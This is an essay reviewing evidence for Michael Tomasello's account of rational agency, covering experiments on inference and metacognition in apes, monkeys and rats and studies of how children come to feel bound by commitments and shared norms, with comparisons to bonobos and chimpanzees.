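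Parrots are less of a problem for him because he already accepts that they and crows evolved executive control independently. *Grey parrots use inferential reasoning based on acoustic cues alone* (Schloegl, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012) reported that grey parrots could use the silence of a shaken container, as Call's apes had. This would be convergent evolution, so it doesn't affect when the ability arose among primates. But the finding makes it harder to argue that the ability depends on anything unique to great apes.

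Tomasello's better defence relies on hidden causes instead of exclusion. The macaque study notes that several species succeed when one inference is enough and fail when they need two, as with a silent cup. Apes also did better than dogs with causal cues. He lacks a wide comparison of apes and monkeys on the same causal tasks, with the same amount of prior experience. The grape wager would be a fairer test of exclusion than four cups, because it involves only one piece of hidden food and two places. If baboons also gave up their cup after seeing the grape under the other one, it would be difficult to maintain that reasoning by exclusion began with apes.

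## Do great apes check their own reasons?

According to Tomasello, a rational agent must both draw inferences, such as where food is hidden, and monitor its own decisions, changing them when it has a reason to. Psychologists call the second ability metacognition, a term that covers any monitoring or control of one's own knowledge, confidence or reasoning.

Feeling unsure is much less demanding than evaluating the grounds of a belief. O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022), in *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, describe someone who believes it is sunny and plans to go to the beach. When the dog comes in soaking wet, she looks out of the window again, because she knows what she believed and why, and sees that the wet dog is evidence against that belief. An animal might hesitate over a hard choice without being able to evaluate its beliefs in this way, and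 most experiments on monkeys and rats test only for hesitation.

### Declining a test

Robert Hampton (2001) showed two male rhesus monkeys a picture on a touch screen and then made them wait, often long enough to forget it. On two thirds of trials, the monkey could then choose to take a memory test or decline it for a guaranteed food pellet. A correct answer on the test earned a peanut, which the monkeys preferred to the pellet. On the remaining trials, the monkey had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on the tests they had to take, so they must have tended to decline when they had forgotten.

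*Metacognition in the Rat* (Foote and Crystal, 2007) used noises instead of pictures. A rat heard a burst of noise and later had to press one lever if it was short (2 to 3.6 seconds, according to Scientific American's *Rat-Think*) and another if it was long (4.4 to 8 seconds). Before the levers appeared, the rat could poke its nose into one opening to take the test or another to decline it. Crystal (2019) reports that a correct answer earned six pellets, a wrong answer earned none, and declining earned three. Rats declined more often when the noise was hard to classify. As the noises became harder to classify, accuracy also fell more steeply when rats were forced to take the test than when they had chosen to take it.

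A rat could produce both results without knowing anything about its own knowledge. Suppose its tendency to answer "short" has a strength of 1 after a 2-second noise, 0.4 after 4 seconds and 0.16 after 8. Its tendency to answer "long" is the mirror image. Declining always earns the same reward, so the tendency to decline stays at, say, 0.5. If the rat follows its strongest tendency, it will answer after very short and very long noises and decline in the middle, where both answers have a strength of only 0.4. It will also do better on tests it chooses, because it declines some of the noises it mishears. If it hears a 3.6-second noise as 4 seconds, for example, it will decline, but it would be likely to answer wrongly if it had to answer. J. David Smith and colleagues (2008) showed that a model of this kind reproduces the pattern researchers had taken as evidence of metacognition. Jozefowiez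 and colleagues, in *Metacognition in animals*, also question whether the two usual criteria (declining more when the test is harder, and doing better on chosen tests) are enough.

The rewards in the rat experiment create another problem. Declining the test earns three pellets, while taking it earns six for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. Even a rat that guesses earns three on average, so it never gains by declining. *Metacognition in the rat*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection and quotes Foote and Crystal on five rats that took the test on about 98 per cent of trials. Foote and Crystal thought that these rats had failed to learn what the openings were for, but the rats may have learned it. If so, the evidence for metacognition comes only from the few remaining rats, which declined although they gained nothing by it.

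The macaque evidence is better. Hampton's monkeys had to decide whether to take the test before they saw it, so they could not have been reacting to how hard it looked. They might still have learned, over long training, which outward signs go with failure. *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness* (Templer and Hampton, 2011) addressed this criticism by changing the test in several ways to see whether the monkeys still declined at the right times. According to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, macaques tend to decline after longer delays and when the experimenter has shown them no picture to remember. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, they also declined more often when it was hard to remember which of two pictures had come first.

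These monkeys were evidently responding to the state of their own memory. But a weak memory may simply prompt them to decline, much as an empty stomach prompts an animal to eat. The philosopher Joëlle Proust calls this kind of regulation procedural metacognition, because the animal uses a feeling about how its thinking is going and needs no concept of memory or belief. O'Madagain and colleagues cite a report that honey bees also avoid difficult choices, so declining a test can hardly be what makes apes rational agents.

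### Looking before choosing

Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter (2001) let apes get the missing information instead of avoiding the test. They hid food in one of two tubes, either in full view of the ape or behind a screen. The three chimpanzees and three orangutans could bend down and look through the tubes before choosing one. They looked more often in trials where they had not seen the food being hidden. In those trials, they found the food 83 per cent of the time if they looked and 45 per cent if they didn't.

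An ape could do this out of simple habit, by looking around whenever no food is in sight and taking the food once it sees some. It would not need to know that it is ignorant. The philosopher Peter Carruthers proposes something similar. On his account, which Proust (2019) contrasts with her own, animals have a basic questioning attitude directed at the world. An ape that wonders where the food is will go and look, without having to think "I don't know where the food is".

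Some of the apes' behaviour does not fit the habit well. The habit would have kept them searching after they saw that one tube was empty, but on 27 per cent of trials they took the other without looking into it. When Call and Carpenter gave 11 chimpanzees three tubes, however, the chimpanzees took the last one unseen on only 14 per cent of the trials in which the first two were empty. They also went on looking in about half of the trials in which their first look had found the food, perhaps just because they liked looking through tubes.

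Call (2010), in *Do apes know that they could be wrong*, tested 26 apes of four species to address such criticisms. The apes usually chose correctly when they had watched the food being hidden, but they checked more often when the food was better, as people check for their passport more than for their toothbrush. They also checked less when a rattle had told them where the food was. If they simply looked whenever the food was out of sight, the rattle would have made no difference. Call's results suggest that the apes' looking depended on how sure they were and how much they would lose by choosing wrongly, but don't show that the apes considered why they were sure.

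### When two views disagree

O'Madagain and colleagues, including Call and Tomasello, therefore gave apes evidence against something they already believed. They showed 18 apes two boxes with windows, one containing a bigger reward than the other. After the ape chose a box, they turned both boxes to show a second view. On some trials, lenses in the windows now made the smaller reward look like the larger one. The ape could peek in from the top before making its final choice. The researchers also tested 64 three-year-olds and 66 five-year-olds.

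Across all the participants, peeking was more common when the views disagreed (χ² = 16.1, p < 0.0001). The apes and the five-year-olds seem to have produced this effect, since the three-year-olds peeked slightly more when the views agreed. But the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.33), so the experiment is weaker evidence about apes in particular than the paper's title suggests.

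The apes may also have looked again because the disagreement surprised them, since one reward seemed to have shrunk. O'Madagain and colleagues reply that an automatic reaction would have led to random searching, whereas the participants looked in the right place. I think this reply is weak because the researchers kept only participants that had already peeked in warm-up trials where peeking was the only way to see the rewards.

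Their better reply is that when the views disagreed, participants were more likely to look first in the box that the earlier view had favoured (z = 7.93). The earlier evidence was clearly still affecting them. That could mean that they were comparing two reasons, or only that they were still drawn to their first choice.

Helming, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2024) also distinguish looking for additional information from rechecking evidence one has already seen. Someone who looks for more may only realise that there is more to see, without doubting her interpretation of what she first saw. The same may be true of the apes, since peeking from the top gave them a new view.

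### Stronger and weaker clues

Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues (2025) reported five experiments in *Science* on how chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda respond to conflicting clues. Each experiment included 15 to 23 chimpanzees, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*. A chimpanzee chose a box based on one clue, received another, and could then change its mind. The table compares the chimpanzees with an imaginary associative learner that has learned how often each clue goes with food. This learner adds up the clues for each box and picks the box with the highest total.

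| Experiment | Clues | What the chimpanzees tended to do | What the associative learner would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A weaker clue for one box and a stronger clue for the other, in either order | Switch if the stronger clue came second, stay if it came first | The same |
| 3 | Sight of food in one box, a rattle from another, nothing from a third; the first box is then removed | Choose the box that rattled | The same |
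| 4 | A clue followed by either a repeat of it or a new clue | Change their minds more often after the new clue | Respond to both, unless repeated clues lose their effect |
| 5 | A clue whose source turns out to be something other than food | Switch to the other box | Stay, unless it has learned what the source means |

In the first two of these experiments, with 15 chimpanzees, the order of the clues had a clear effect (χ² = 14.0 and 20.5, both p < 0.001), according to Schleihauf's conference abstract *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026). These values make chance an unlikely explanation but don't measure the size of the effect. The effect is large on either of two other reported figures. Engelmann told Krywko (2025), in *The evolution of rationality*, that the chimpanzees followed the evidence in about 80 per cent of cases. In a commentary reported in the Financial Times' *Chimpanzees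 are better at reasoning than we thought*, the anthropologist Brian Hare puts rational choices at two or three times the number of non-rational ones, or 67 to 75 per cent of the total.

The first three experiments don't rule out associative learning. The chimpanzees favored a rattle over crumbs and the sight of food over a rattle, but a fixed ranking of the three clues would produce the same choices. Engelmann himself thinks that many other animals would pass the first test. The fourth experiment is harder to explain by association, although animals commonly stop responding to a repeated sound. Also, one of the new clues was a second piece of food dropping into the box, which gave the chimpanzee a larger possible reward as well as more evidence.

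### The stone in the box

The fifth experiment tests whether chimpanzees give up a belief when they lose their reason for holding it. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, use an example to distinguish this from ordinary counterevidence. If you believe there are apples in the cupboard, but open it and find none, you have direct evidence that your belief is false. If you instead learn that someone put a hallucinogenic pill in your coffee before you saw the apples, you lose your reason for believing in them, but they may still be there. Philosophers call finding the cupboard empty an overriding defeater and learning about the pill an undermining one. Blakey and colleagues classify the conflicting views in O'Madagain's study as overriding.

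Schleihauf and her colleagues tested 22 chimpanzees in two versions of the experiment. In one, the chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled, and the experimenter then took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. In the other, the chimpanzee chose a box after seeing food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or a clear screen. The chimpanzees switched boxes more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen (χ² = 16.3, p < 0.001), and the effect did not differ detectably between the two versions.

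A simple association can explain how chimpanzees respond to the picture, since they now associate the sight of the apple with the screen instead of the box. It explains their response to the stone less easily, because the stone and the leaf both came out of the box that had rattled, and neither was the reward. To treat them differently, a chimpanzee has to know something about which objects rattle, or learn during the experiment to try the other box after seeing a stone.

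Knowing what rattles may be enough, however. Suppose that the food is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, that it always rattles when its box is shaken, and that one box in ten contains a loose stone. A rattle from box 1 then favours that box by 10 to 1. If a trail of peanuts favours box 2 by 3 to 1, the combined odds are 10 to 3 for box 1, a 77 per cent chance that the food is there. If a stone then comes out of box 1, the noise no longer favours either box, because the stone would have rattled wherever the food was. Only the trail still counts, and the chance that the food is in box 1 drops to 25 per cent. If a leaf had come out instead, the chance would have stayed at 77 per cent, because a leaf doesn't rattle.

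Every term in this calculation refers to boxes, stones and food, so a chimpanzee could make the right choice by working out what caused the noise, without thinking about its own belief. Blakey and colleagues argue that responding to an undermining defeater requires a subject to identify its evidence as evidence and judge it misleading, but the calculation suggests that this isn't always necessary. Engelmann disagrees. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, he says the behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the study, agrees with him but leaves open what the chimpanzees' reflection consists of. The experiment is good evidence that chimpanzees can withdraw a conclusion when they learn that something else caused the noise it was based on, but weaker evidence that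 they have a separate reflective tier that inspects the conclusion.

### Other chimpanzees' evidence

O'Madagain and colleagues also tested whether disagreement with a partner makes apes check. The subject saw the reward go into one box, but a hidden mechanism led the partner to see it in the other and choose that one. Children of both ages peeked more after a disagreement, but the 17 apes appeared to ignore it. The apes had been paying attention, because they followed the partner's choice 63 per cent of the time when they had no information of their own.

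In a new experiment described in Schleihauf's 2026 abstract, 22 chimpanzees saw a competitor choose the opposite box. They could tell whether the competitor had evidence, even when they could not see it. They changed their choice more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did (z = 2.02, p = 0.043). This seems to conflict with the earlier study, but the two are compatible because the apes in the earlier study had watched the reward go into a box and had no obvious reason to trust their partner more than themselves. The new effect is only just significant, though, and needs to be replicated.

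### Apes only, or other mammals too?

Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) describe a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control their own cognition. If these primates inherited the ability to monitor uncertainty from a common ancestor, it is older than the apes. The rat results are too easy to explain in other ways to show that it is much older than that.

Tomasello can accept this. He already grants that many mammals monitor their own behaviour, and claims that apes also monitor the goals and perceptions behind their decisions. His boundary between apes and other mammals then depends on experiments like the one with the stone, which still lack a comparison with monkeys. Engelmann expects only chimpanzees, and perhaps bonobos, to pass the fourth and fifth experiments. His team is repeating the work with capuchins, baboons, rhesus macaques and children. No results from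 the monkeys, and no independent replication with chimpanzees, seem to have appeared by October 2026.

Blakey and colleagues tested whether 39 dogs, 21 pigs and 36 two-year-old children respond to undermining evidence. One person reliably indicated where a reward was, while another was right only half the time. The subjects should have become wary of the unreliable person even when that person used a new signal, but they followed both people about equally. This is poor evidence that dogs and pigs lack the ability, because the children also failed, and because the subjects had to work out over many trials who was unreliable, whereas Schleihauf's chimpanzees only had to see a stone.

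The case for a new tier in apes currently rests on an ability that researchers have demonstrated in chimpanzees but barely looked for in monkeys. Hampton (2019) suggests that metacognition may depend on how much executive function a species has, on whether its way of life makes metacognition useful, or on both. If it depends on executive function, chimpanzees could differ from macaques only in degree, without having an extra level of control.

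## How do children come to feel bound by shared rules?

What distinguishes Tomasello's fourth kind of agent must come from its relations with others, because the individual has no extra tier of control. Suppose two friends agree to paint a fence. Halfway through, one would rather go swimming, but she stays because she said she would help. Tomasello calls what keeps her there a sense of obligation. He believes only humans have it, and that children acquire it first towards a partner and later towards a whole group.

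### How a wish becomes an obligation

In *The moral psychology of obligation*, Tomasello (2020) contrasts obligation with a pressure that other primates also feel. An ape that wants an apple feels pressure to climb the tree, but only as long as it wants the apple. An obligation persists even after the desire has gone, and it gives someone else the right to complain if it is not met.

Tomasello argues that working together turns the first kind of pressure into the second. Suppose two children can get sweets out of a box only if one holds the lid open while the other reaches in. Both know what the holder has to do, and the same standard applies to whoever holds the lid, since they could swap places. Both helped to get the sweets, so neither has a better claim to them. If the holder wanders off, the other can say, "You have to hold it!" The holder would have said the same if their roles were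 reversed, so she accepts the complaint as deserved. Next time, she can make it to herself before she lets go. In Tomasello's terms, the "we" they have formed now regulates each of them.

He also gives an evolutionary reason for taking such complaints seriously. Among early humans, a protest gave a bad partner the chance to improve before the others dropped her. But he denies that obligation is just worry about one's reputation. Someone who cares only about what others think may feel ashamed if they find out what she did, but to feel guilty she must judge herself by standards she shares with them.

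The second step extends this to a culture. Tomasello thinks that once groups grew large, people had to recognise fellow members by their speech, dress and customs. Anyone could now correct a stranger on behalf of the group. A child has no part in making her group's norms, so Tomasello needs to explain why she accepts them as legitimate. He suggests that she identifies with the group and comes to see herself as a kind of co-author of its rules. This is less convincing than his account of partners, because partners have agreed to something.

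### Is a shared goal enough?

In a commentary published with the article, the philosopher Michael Bratman, whose theory of joint action Tomasello draws on, imagines a child and an adult playing with a ball. The child wants them to play together and sees that this requires her to pass the ball, so she passes it. She shares a goal with the adult, but she need not think that she owes him the ball. Tomasello himself says that children can play with an adult without any commitment. Bratman concludes that the obligation must come from the assurances that partners give each other. People can also give assurances without acting together, as when someone makes a promise she doesn't intend to keep. If he is right, much of the obligation that Tomasello attributes to the "we" comes from these assurances.

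Another philosopher, Philip Pettit, puts the problem as a dilemma. If joint action involves no obligation, Tomasello has to say where obligation comes from. If it does, he has assumed what he set out to explain.

Tomasello replies that commitments come in degrees. He cites a 2018 experiment by Barbora Siposova and colleagues. While each child was collecting small rewards, a larger one appeared that the child could get only with an adult's help. The adult looked excitedly at the child and then at the larger reward, but proposed nothing. The children went for the larger reward, and often scolded the adult if she then failed to do her part. Children could therefore progress from simple coordination to meaningful looks, and then to spoken agreements, which create a stronger sense of obligation.

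This explains how an obligation might grow stronger, but not how the first weak one arises. The adult's look is also a sort of assurance, so the experiment fits Bratman's account at least as well as Tomasello's. Tomasello's point about equality is a better answer. Partners who see that they could change places have a reason to treat each other alike, even if no one has promised anything. That partly explains fair shares, but not why a person should finish a job she would rather abandon.

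The philosopher Stephen Darwall, whose account of obligation Tomasello builds on, objects that obligation is not a psychological phenomenon. Tomasello replies that a psychologist can explain why people feel they ought to do something without settling what they ought to do. This reply seems right, though limited.

Jeremy Carpendale and Charlie Lewis argue in *Tomasello's tin man of moral obligation needs a heart* (2020) that obligation grows out of the mutual affection between infants and their caregivers. Tomasello answers that many mammals care devotedly for their young without acquiring any sense of obligation, which shows that affection can't be sufficient, though it may still be necessary.

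### Children and their partners

Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, tested 16 children aged 18 months and 16 aged 24 months. Each child did four activities that required an adult partner. In one, they had to pull both ends of a tube to open it, and the handles were too far apart for the child to reach both. At set points the adult stopped for 15 seconds, watching the child but not responding. Every child tried at least once to get the adult to rejoin by communicating with him, but none of the three young, human-raised chimpanzees did.

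The children may have been trying to restore a shared goal, or they may only have wanted the adult's help. Tomasello cites a later experiment in which children tried to bring the partner back even though they could have got the same result alone. This counts against the idea that they wanted him only for his help. But wanting company is still a preference, and these experiments don't show that the children thought the adult owed them anything.

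Maria Gräfenhain and colleagues (2009) tested whether agreeing to play together changes how young children behave in *Young children's understanding of joint commitments*. In their first experiment, an adult either agreed with the child to play a game together or just joined in with what the child was doing, and later stopped playing. The 24 three-year-olds tried to re-engage her, or waited for her, more often if there had been an agreement. The 24 two-year-olds reacted the same way in both cases. In the second experiment, the experimenters tempted 30 three-year-olds and 30 four-year-olds away from the game. According to *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, children of both ages were more likely to acknowledge that they were leaving if they had made a joint commitment, for example by looking at the adult or handing her something. Tomasello writes that children do none of this without a commitment,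 which overstates the finding that they do it less often.

Taking leave is good evidence because the child is regulating herself. Saying goodbye takes a little time and brings her no obvious benefit. Parents teach children to do it, but a general habit of politeness would have appeared in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference between them. A more specific habit, such as taking leave of people who have invited you to play, could still explain it.

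In *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments*, Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello (2013) had three-year-olds either agree to do a puzzle with a puppet or do their own puzzle beside it. The children who had agreed were more likely to wait for the puppet, help it and take over its role when necessary. They were not clearly more likely to divide the rewards equally or less likely to tell on the puppet for cheating, although Tomasello's 2020 article lists less tattling among the effects of a commitment.

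Equal sharing seems to depend on how children obtained the rewards. In *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees* (2011), Katharina Hamann and colleagues had pairs of three-year-olds work together for toys and arranged for one child to get more. About three quarters of the time, the luckier child handed over enough to make the shares equal. Children shared less equally when they had received the toys without working or had worked separately, so effort alone doesn't explain the result. Chimpanzees shared as often without collaboration as with it.

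The children gave only enough to equalise the shares, so they weren't simply being generous. Tomasello infers that they felt they should share fairly. However, the child with fewer toys often remarked on it, and some of the sharing may have been a response to that. Children may also just like equal shares after working together, much as they like taking turns.

Three-year-olds have a patchy understanding of what commitments involve. In *Should I stay or should I go?*, a partner left a joint activity either for fun or to help someone in distress, and three-year-olds reacted much the same to both, although an adult would normally excuse the second partner. Even so, 18 per cent of the children used normative language when they let the partner go and 19 per cent when they protested, although nobody had promised to stay. Under philosophers' strict definition, a commitment exists when one person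 expresses a willingness to do her part, the other acknowledges it, and both know that this has happened. *The Sense of Commitment* suggests that very young children may not grasp all of this, though they seem to respond to commitments in some looser sense.

### Why do children protest?

The best-known evidence for the second step comes from Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Tomasello's *The sources of normativity* (2008). An adult taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game. A puppet then asked to join in and made a move that broke the game's rules. In a control condition, the puppet made the same move when it broke no rule. Children of both ages protested, criticised or tried to teach the puppet more often when the move was a mistake, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly.

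The control shows that the children weren't just reacting to an odd movement. They may still have been surprised, because they had learned to expect a different move in that game. A later experiment that Tomasello cites has the same weakness. Children protested when someone who had agreed to a rule broke it, but not when someone who hadn't agreed did. An agreement creates an obligation, but it also makes people expect the rule to be followed. A better test would use a puppet that cheated every time. By the tenth round the children would expect the cheating, so surprise wouldn't explain why a child was still protesting.

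Children may also want to please the adult who taught them the game. This explanation works less well for five-year-olds. In other experiments, they invented rules with their peers and then enforced them on newcomers with phrases like "You have to play it this way", though no adult had set the rules. But Tomasello thinks the change begins two years earlier, at age three.

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that children correct others by copying adults. Adults tell small children every day that something isn't done like that, and children could learn both the words and when to use them. Tomasello also expects children to learn norms from others, but he needs evidence that they have gone beyond copying and see the correction as justified.

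Enforcing a rule is also different from feeling bound by it. In *I Should but I Won't* (2013), Craig Smith, Peter Blake and Paul Harris asked children aged three to eight how they should divide some stickers with another child. Even the youngest said they should share equally, but they kept more for themselves when given the chance. Only the seven- and eight-year-olds mostly did what they had said was right. A protest shows that a child applies a standard to someone else, which is much easier than giving up stickers.

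Better evidence of obligation comes from what children demand of themselves. In experiments that Tomasello cites, three-year-olds who have made a joint commitment resist a bribe that would benefit only them more often than those who have not, and children who accidentally spoil a playmate's work make an effort to repair it. These cases involve partners rather than cultural norms, so they support the first step of his account more than the second.

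### Rules in different societies

Most of these children came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Tomasello concedes that he can't claim his account holds for all humans until researchers have comparable evidence from other societies.

In *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues (2022) taught a sorting game to 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies, both small and large. Each child then watched another child who seemed to be breaking the rules. In all eight societies, children intervened more often than when the other child was following the rules, but how often and in what way varied a good deal. Some relied more on words, while others used gestures or moved things themselves. When children intervened, the other child was more likely to adopt their rule.

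The tendency to correct others seems general, but children evidently learn how to do it from the people around them. The tendency itself could also be learned, if adults everywhere correct children. By the age of five, every child in the study had been corrected for years.

Bailey House and colleagues (2020) studied sharing instead, in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*. Across eight societies, people's judgments about the right way to share predicted what adults in the same society did. The researchers also presented children with new norms about sharing. Children became more responsive to these norms in middle childhood, and did so similarly in all eight societies. At around the same age, the amount children shared began to differ between societies.

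We would expect this if children everywhere become sensitive to norms and then learn different ones. But the timing complicates Tomasello's account. Children start to correct other people's mistakes at two or three, but a norm affects what they give away much more strongly some years later, which fits the sticker experiment. If feeling bound means that children follow a rule even when they lose something by it, this takes much longer to develop than protesting at a puppet's mistakes.

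Cultures also differ in what creates an obligation. In another commentary on Tomasello's article, Andrea Bender describes a study of conditional promises, such as "If you help me, I'll help you", in Germany, China and Tonga. In Tonga, making the promise put pressure on the listener to help and reduced the speaker's obligation to keep it. Bender links this to a strong local duty to help others. Germans would expect the promise to bind the speaker, so even the rule that people must keep their promises is partly taught.

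### Does childhood repeat evolution?

Tomasello (2024), in *Agency and Cognitive Development*, puts both kinds of shared agency on the same timetable as the tiers of individual control.

| Age | Control of own behaviour | Shared agency | What the child can now represent | Where the lineage is supposed to have reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From birth | Goal-directed | None yet | What is actually the case | Early vertebrates |
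| 9–12 months | Intentional | Joint, with a partner | What might be the case, and how others see it | Early mammals for intentional control; early humans for joint agency |
| 3–4 years | Metacognitive | Collective, with a group | What is objectively so, and what one must do | Early great apes for metacognition; *Homo sapiens* for collective agency |

Children develop the kinds of individual control in the order Tomasello proposes for evolution, and they form partnerships before they identify with groups. But they develop joint agency well before metacognition, whereas in his evolutionary account metacognition came first. In *Becoming Human* (2019) he described development as "mirroring the phylogenetic sequence", but he meant only joint and collective agency.

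The mismatch doesn't refute his evolutionary order, since natural selection can make an ability develop at an earlier age. For the same reason, the partial match is poor evidence for that order.

Some of the experiments don't fit the timetable's order either. Two-year-olds corrected the puppet in Rakoczy's study, but in Gräfenhain's first experiment children of that age didn't distinguish between an agreed game and a casual one. They seem to have enforced rules before they understood commitments to partners. Tomasello could say that the two-year-olds had learned the game by playing it with an adult, and so were defending a partnership rather than a group's norm. That seems reasonable, but it weakens the case for treating the same protests by three-year-olds as evidence of collective agency.

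Moll, Nichols and Mackey (2020), in *Rethinking Human Development and the Shared Intentionality Hypothesis*, criticise the timetable of *Becoming Human* at three points. Tomasello had claimed that children do not relate to others as "second persons" (partners who can make demands on one another) until about age three. Moll and colleagues point out that babies of two or three months smile and coo at people, and that young infants get upset if an adult suddenly stops responding. Infants clearly expect a response, but whether that makes them second persons depends mostly on how one defines the term, because nobody claims that a baby holds her mother to an agreement.

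Another criticism concerns false beliefs. In the usual test, a character puts chocolate in one place, somebody moves it while he is away, and three-year-olds say that he will look where it is now. Tomasello suggested that infants can track what others have experienced, and that three-year-olds fail because they have just discovered objective facts and rely on them too much. Moll and colleagues answer that two-year-olds also fail when asked directly, and that three-year-olds do better than two-year-olds on indirect tests. These results look like steady progress, with a major change at four or five that Tomasello's theory plays down. His 2024 timetable, which places metacognition at three to four, reduces the disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

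### "Our" rules, or just the rules?

Moll and colleagues' remaining criticism concerns a central part of collective agency, the idea of a group's shared way of doing things. When a mother shows her daughter how to prepare a potato, the girl may take it to be the right way to prepare potatoes without thinking of it as the way "we" do it, as opposed to some other people. Children who use a family word at school may discover only from their classmates' puzzled looks that not everyone knows it. Moll and colleagues therefore think that a three-year-old corrects a mistake because she believes there is one correct way of doing the task, which requires no idea of a group.

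They also doubt that three-year-olds are ready for the competition between groups that Tomasello thinks drove this stage of evolution. In a 2013 experiment by Beate Priewasser and colleagues, children raced an opponent to fill a stick with beads. Those younger than four or five didn't realise that they could hold the opponent back by taking beads from the pile he needed. Their failure is a problem for Tomasello only if children must repeat the conditions under which an ability evolved, which he doesn't need to claim.

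Tomasello reports that children as young as four or five prefer to stay with a group an experimenter has just assigned them to, even if it means losing a game. Preschool children also enforce a game's conventions on members of their own group but not on outsiders. If they thought there was only one right way to play, we would expect them to correct outsiders too.

But this evidence is also inconclusive, because an outsider may well not know the rules. In other experiments, children didn't protest when a partner failed out of ignorance, so a child who thought the rules were universal might still excuse an outsider. Researchers could test this by having the child watch the outsider learn the game before he breaks its rules. If she still didn't protest, she would be treating the rules as her own group's.

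Preschoolers object when an outsider harms a member of their group. In *The Moral Psychology of Obligation by Michael Tomasello*, Killen and Dahl (2020) raise the objection that moral judgements don't depend on what one's group thinks and also apply to people outside it. Tomasello cites work by Marjorie Rhodes in which three- and four-year-olds heard about two invented groups, the flurps and the zazes. The children expected group members not to harm one another, and thought it less bad for them to harm outsiders. They had no such expectation about helping, so they weren't just assuming that people are nicer to their own side.

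However, those children were judging other people's groups, and in the experiment on harm the victim belonged to the child's own group. A fairer test of Killen and Dahl's view would have a member of the child's own group harm an outsider. If preschoolers protested as strongly for the outsider as for a member of their own group, at least some of their sense of right and wrong would not depend on belonging to a "we".

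## Do other animals have norms or commitments?

When a child tells off a puppet for breaking a rule, this is evidence for a distinctively human kind of agent only if other animals do nothing similar. Tomasello claims that only humans form joint goals that bind both partners and hold themselves and others to shared standards. In *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, Tomasello (2022) lists signs of commitment that he would accept from an ape. The ape might keep working until its partner also had a reward, protest when a partner quit, or take leave of its partner before quitting itself. He also lists apologies, requests for permission and guilt, and concedes that such signs will be difficult to find in animals without language.

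### Partners or tools?

Chimpanzees are quite good at working together. They open a door to let in a partner they need, choose the more effective of two partners, and hand over the tool the partner needs for its role. But they rarely arrange anything in advance. In a 2014 experiment by Shona Duguid and colleagues, two chimpanzees were each eating raisins when bananas appeared a few metres away. They could get the bananas only if both went, and going meant losing the raisins. On almost every trial, one chimpanzee set off and the other followed. They did worse when a barrier made it hard to see each other, yet they never called or gestured before leaving the raisins, whereas children often did.

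Chimpanzees also share food differently from children, who tend to even out the rewards after working together. Papadopoulos (2023), in *Zhuangzi and collaboration in animals*, cites studies in which chimpanzees shared more with neighbours and friends than with collaborators. Tomasello thinks chimpanzees treat collaborators as useful social tools. Papadopoulos replies that humans don't always favour collaborators either. People on the Taimyr Peninsula in Siberia, for example, share meat widely in their community, regardless of who hunted it. The way chimpanzees share suggests that they don't think working together gives a partner a special claim to the food, but it doesn't show that they lack norms.

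### Bonobos that go back

For *Bonobos engage in joint commitment*, Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2020) interrupted bonobos at a French zoo that were grooming each other, grooming themselves or playing alone. A keeper either called one bonobo over and gave it food, or rattled a sliding door, which normally signals food for the whole group. Pairs resumed grooming after about 80 per cent of interruptions of either kind. Bonobos interrupted in a solitary activity resumed it after only 50 per cent of calls and 66 per cent of door noises. The pairs nearly always went back to the same spot and hardly ever groomed anyone else first.

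Tomasello answers that the bonobos may just prefer social activities to solitary ones. Heesen and colleagues had anticipated this, pointing out that the bonobo doing the grooming was more likely to restart it than the one receiving it, although being groomed is presumably more pleasant. This is a weak reply, since the groomer may be in a better position to start again. The researchers also found that bonobos signalled more on their return if they had caused the break, which fits a sense of responsibility better. But bonobos signalled less before leaving when the keeper had called them individually than when the door had rattled, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

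The bonobos turned down the interruption in only 3 per cent of trials, whereas three-year-olds who have made a joint commitment resist a personal reward in 70 to 80 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to the bonobos, because a child who takes the reward abandons her partner, but a bonobo can fetch a carrot and come back, as most of them did.

Heesen, Zuberbühler and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions*, recorded what happened when ordinary events interrupted grooming and play among 25 bonobos and 25 chimpanzees at four zoos. Averaged over pairs, the apes resumed after 71 per cent of interruptions with an outside cause, and the two species hardly differed. However, a pause of just over three seconds was enough to count as an interruption, and in most cases neither ape moved away. We don't need to assume a commitment to explain why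 two apes look up at a passing plane and then carry on grooming.

When food interrupted an activity, the apes resumed it only 28 per cent of the time. Tomasello would expect this, because he thinks partners show commitment when they give something up for it. But the researchers usually counted an activity as over if it hadn't restarted within two minutes, and a meal can easily take longer than that.

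Tomasello's main objection is that these studies, unlike Gräfenhain's with children, don't compare agreed activities with casual ones. Apes can't agree in words, but looks and signals may be a substitute. Heesen's group reports in *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes* (2021) that bonobos and chimpanzees consistently exchange these before they start grooming or playing, and again before they leave. The second exchange looks like taking leave, which is on Tomasello's list. Researchers could test whether apes are more likely to return to a grooming partner if the grooming began with such an exchange. They would have to allow for how keen the apes were, since a keen ape might both signal and return more.

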